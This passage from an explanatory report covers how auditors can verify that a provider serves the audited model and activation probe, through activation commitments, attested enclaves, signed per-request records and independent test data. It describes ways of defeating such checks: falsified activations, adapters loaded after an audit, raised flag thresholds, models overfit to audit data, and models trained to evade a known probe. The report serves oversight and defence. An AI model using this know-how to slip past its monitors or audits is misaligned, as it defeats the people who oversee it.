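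a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i).

Here a_j is the chosen value, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the committed weights, and φ is a simple function that the model applies to the sum. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, their weights are 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Then a_j should be 2.5, and if the company committed to 3.1, the verifier rejects the answer.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to all the activations took 5.8 milliseconds. An earlier zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the same model on the same computer. The newer system's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, but still easy to send.

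The guarantee is much weaker than a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues show that the method works against a provider that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's activations. When they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version, every path they tested revealed a difference. A provider that invents activations is harder to catch. If it falsifies one of the N values in a layer, a random path finds that value with probability 1/N. With 4,096 values, 1,000 paths would find it only about 22% of the time. Yet one altered value can be enough to change a probe's score. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem, but argue that a low chance of detection can still deter cheating if a provider answers many requests and the penalties are severe.

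The method also reveals some of the model's weights and activations to the verifier, which a company with a closed model may not accept.

| Method | Largest test | Cost | Keeps weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits | 48 times the price of a GPU | Yes |
| KNOX | Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters | Under 1%, plus under 7% for the enclave | Yes |
| NanoZK | One layer with activations of 128 numbers | 94 seconds per layer | Yes |
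| Random paths | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds and a 3.4-megabyte proof | No |

### What a hash of the weights misses

All these methods identify a model by a hash of its weights or a commitment to them. This criterion is too strict in some ways and too loose in others for judging whether a probe still works.

Requiring matching hashes is too strict because any change to the weights gives a new hash. Quantizing a model again with a different method changes nearly every stored number, although probes usually keep working. Matching hashes is about the strictest of the equivalence relations that Glukhov asks auditors to choose from. With the quantization step in Attestable Audits, a signed record can link the old hash to the new one and name the method that produced the change. The auditor can then decide whether transfer experiments cover that method. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the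 same step could handle fine-tuning. If the record shows fine-tuning, the auditor should retest the probe, since fine-tuning often makes probes stale.

A weight hash is too loose a check because it leaves out much of the substrate. For example, a server can load a LoRA adapter at runtime without changing the base weight file. Duan found that adapters harm probes about equally whether they are kept separate or merged into the weights. A check of the base model's hash would detect only the merged adapters.

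The number format used for computing can also change without affecting the stored weights, as it did in Rathmayr and colleagues' accident. The system prompt isn't part of the weights either. Sokolov (2026) writes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that reproducing a randomly sampled answer also requires the decoding settings, the random number generator's state and the exact numerical software.

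Attestations can have similar gaps. KNOX limits what an agent's software may do for each request, but the hardware's signature covers the system as it was at launch, so it does not directly confirm that the limits were in force. Duddu and colleagues propose adding these limits to what the chip measures.

### An example record for one probe reading

An auditor could use a system like Attestable Audits to certify a probe's overall accuracy by including the probe in the test code. Certifying one reading on one user's request requires a more detailed record. The table shows an invented example, with shortened hashes, in which a probe has flagged a prompt.

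| Field | Example | Substitution it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of weights | 7c1e… | A different, fine-tuned or requantized model |
| Hash of adapters | None | An adapter loaded after the audit |
| Hash of serving configuration | 42d0… | A different number format or attention software |
| Hash of probe | b93a… | A weaker probe, or different rescaling |
| Layer | 20 | A reading from a layer where the signal is weaker |
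| Token position | Last prompt token | A reading from a less informative token |
| Threshold | 1.0 | A threshold raised to avoid flags |
| Hash of full input | e5f8… | A different prompt, or a missing system prompt |
| Score | 1.2 | A score edited after the enclave signed it |
| Fresh random number | 81927364 | An old record sent again |

The verifier chooses the random number just before the request, so the company can't have prepared the record in advance. The enclave hashes all the fields together and signs the result. Its attestation also has to cover the program that calculates the score, because otherwise the enclave could sign any number a rigged program produced. The enclave would add a hash of the output to connect the reading to an answer.

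Most fields are useful only if the auditor has published the expected values. For example, if the audit record lists no adapters but the record for the hospital's request lists one, the hospital knows that the audit covered a different configuration, even though the weight hashes match.

Sokolov tested a simpler version of this idea with a simulated security chip. The chip signed a hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome together with a fresh random number and a placeholder for the model's hash. The verifier accepted the honest record and detected a changed placeholder, a reused signature, and an altered outcome. Because the chip was simulated, the test shows that the steps fit together but not that real hardware would resist an attack.

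A company might not want every user to see the scores, since an attacker could use them to adjust a prompt until its score falls below the threshold. The company could give users a cryptographic commitment to the score and reveal the score itself only to the auditor.

The enclave would sign a stale probe's score too, so the auditor also needs recent test results for the configuration that the record identifies.

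### A certified model can fail on new data

Luck and colleagues found a gap in audits that prove both a model's identity and its test score. In one experiment, the provider knew the audit data before committing to its model. The model passed with more than 99% accuracy on that data but had less than 30% accuracy on fresh data from the same source. The provider did this without swapping the model or breaking the cryptography.

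They examined nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. For some of these six, the papers give too little detail for a firm verdict but suggest using public test sets. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably reveal the problem.

The remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model and its training data. The provider commits to its model before the auditor draws the test examples. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes such an audit also has the certified property on new data from the same source, up to a small error. The auditor can't keep reusing a test set once the provider has learned much of it.

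This matters for probes because many of the experiments described earlier used public sets such as XSTest. The probe also needs protection, since a provider that knows the probe's weights could train a model to evade it. To keep either side from adapting to the other, the auditor could commit to the probe, wait for the provider to commit to the model, and only then reveal the probe and draw fresh test prompts.

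Testing a probe on fresh data of the same kind can still miss failures on other kinds of data. For example, an independent set of short prompts would not have exposed the Gemini mean probe's failure on long prompts.

### How close these methods are to use

In September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI systems while they run. The ratings draw on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

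- Running models in attested enclaves: two to three years away. The hardware is already on sale, but none of the four companies offers it through its standard model interface.
- A signed certificate for each output: five to ten years away.
- Zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models: five to ten years away.
- Signed evaluation results: also in need of research. Companies publish results but don't sign them cryptographically.
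- Monitoring of activations: at the research stage as a service for customers, although some companies use probes internally.

The estimate for signed certificates looks pessimistic, because KNOX already produces something very similar for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models are harder, because the largest need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet combine them.

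The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also judged that none of the 20 would be adequate against a technically advanced state that was running the model itself.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires much less than any of these methods provide. As adopted in 2024, its Annex VIII lists what providers of high-risk AI systems must enter in an EU database, including the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace it. The annex doesn't require a hash of the weights or define how specific the reference must be. It also doesn't cover a general chatbot that falls outside the Act's high-risk categories.

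The Act requires somewhat more evidence for regulatory sandboxes. Under Article 57, authorities must give companies written proof of the companies' activities there and a report of the results. Duddu and colleagues interpret this as a reason to produce tamper-evident records, but point out that the law doesn't specify a technical method.

A name and version number might therefore be enough for the database, even though a provider can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
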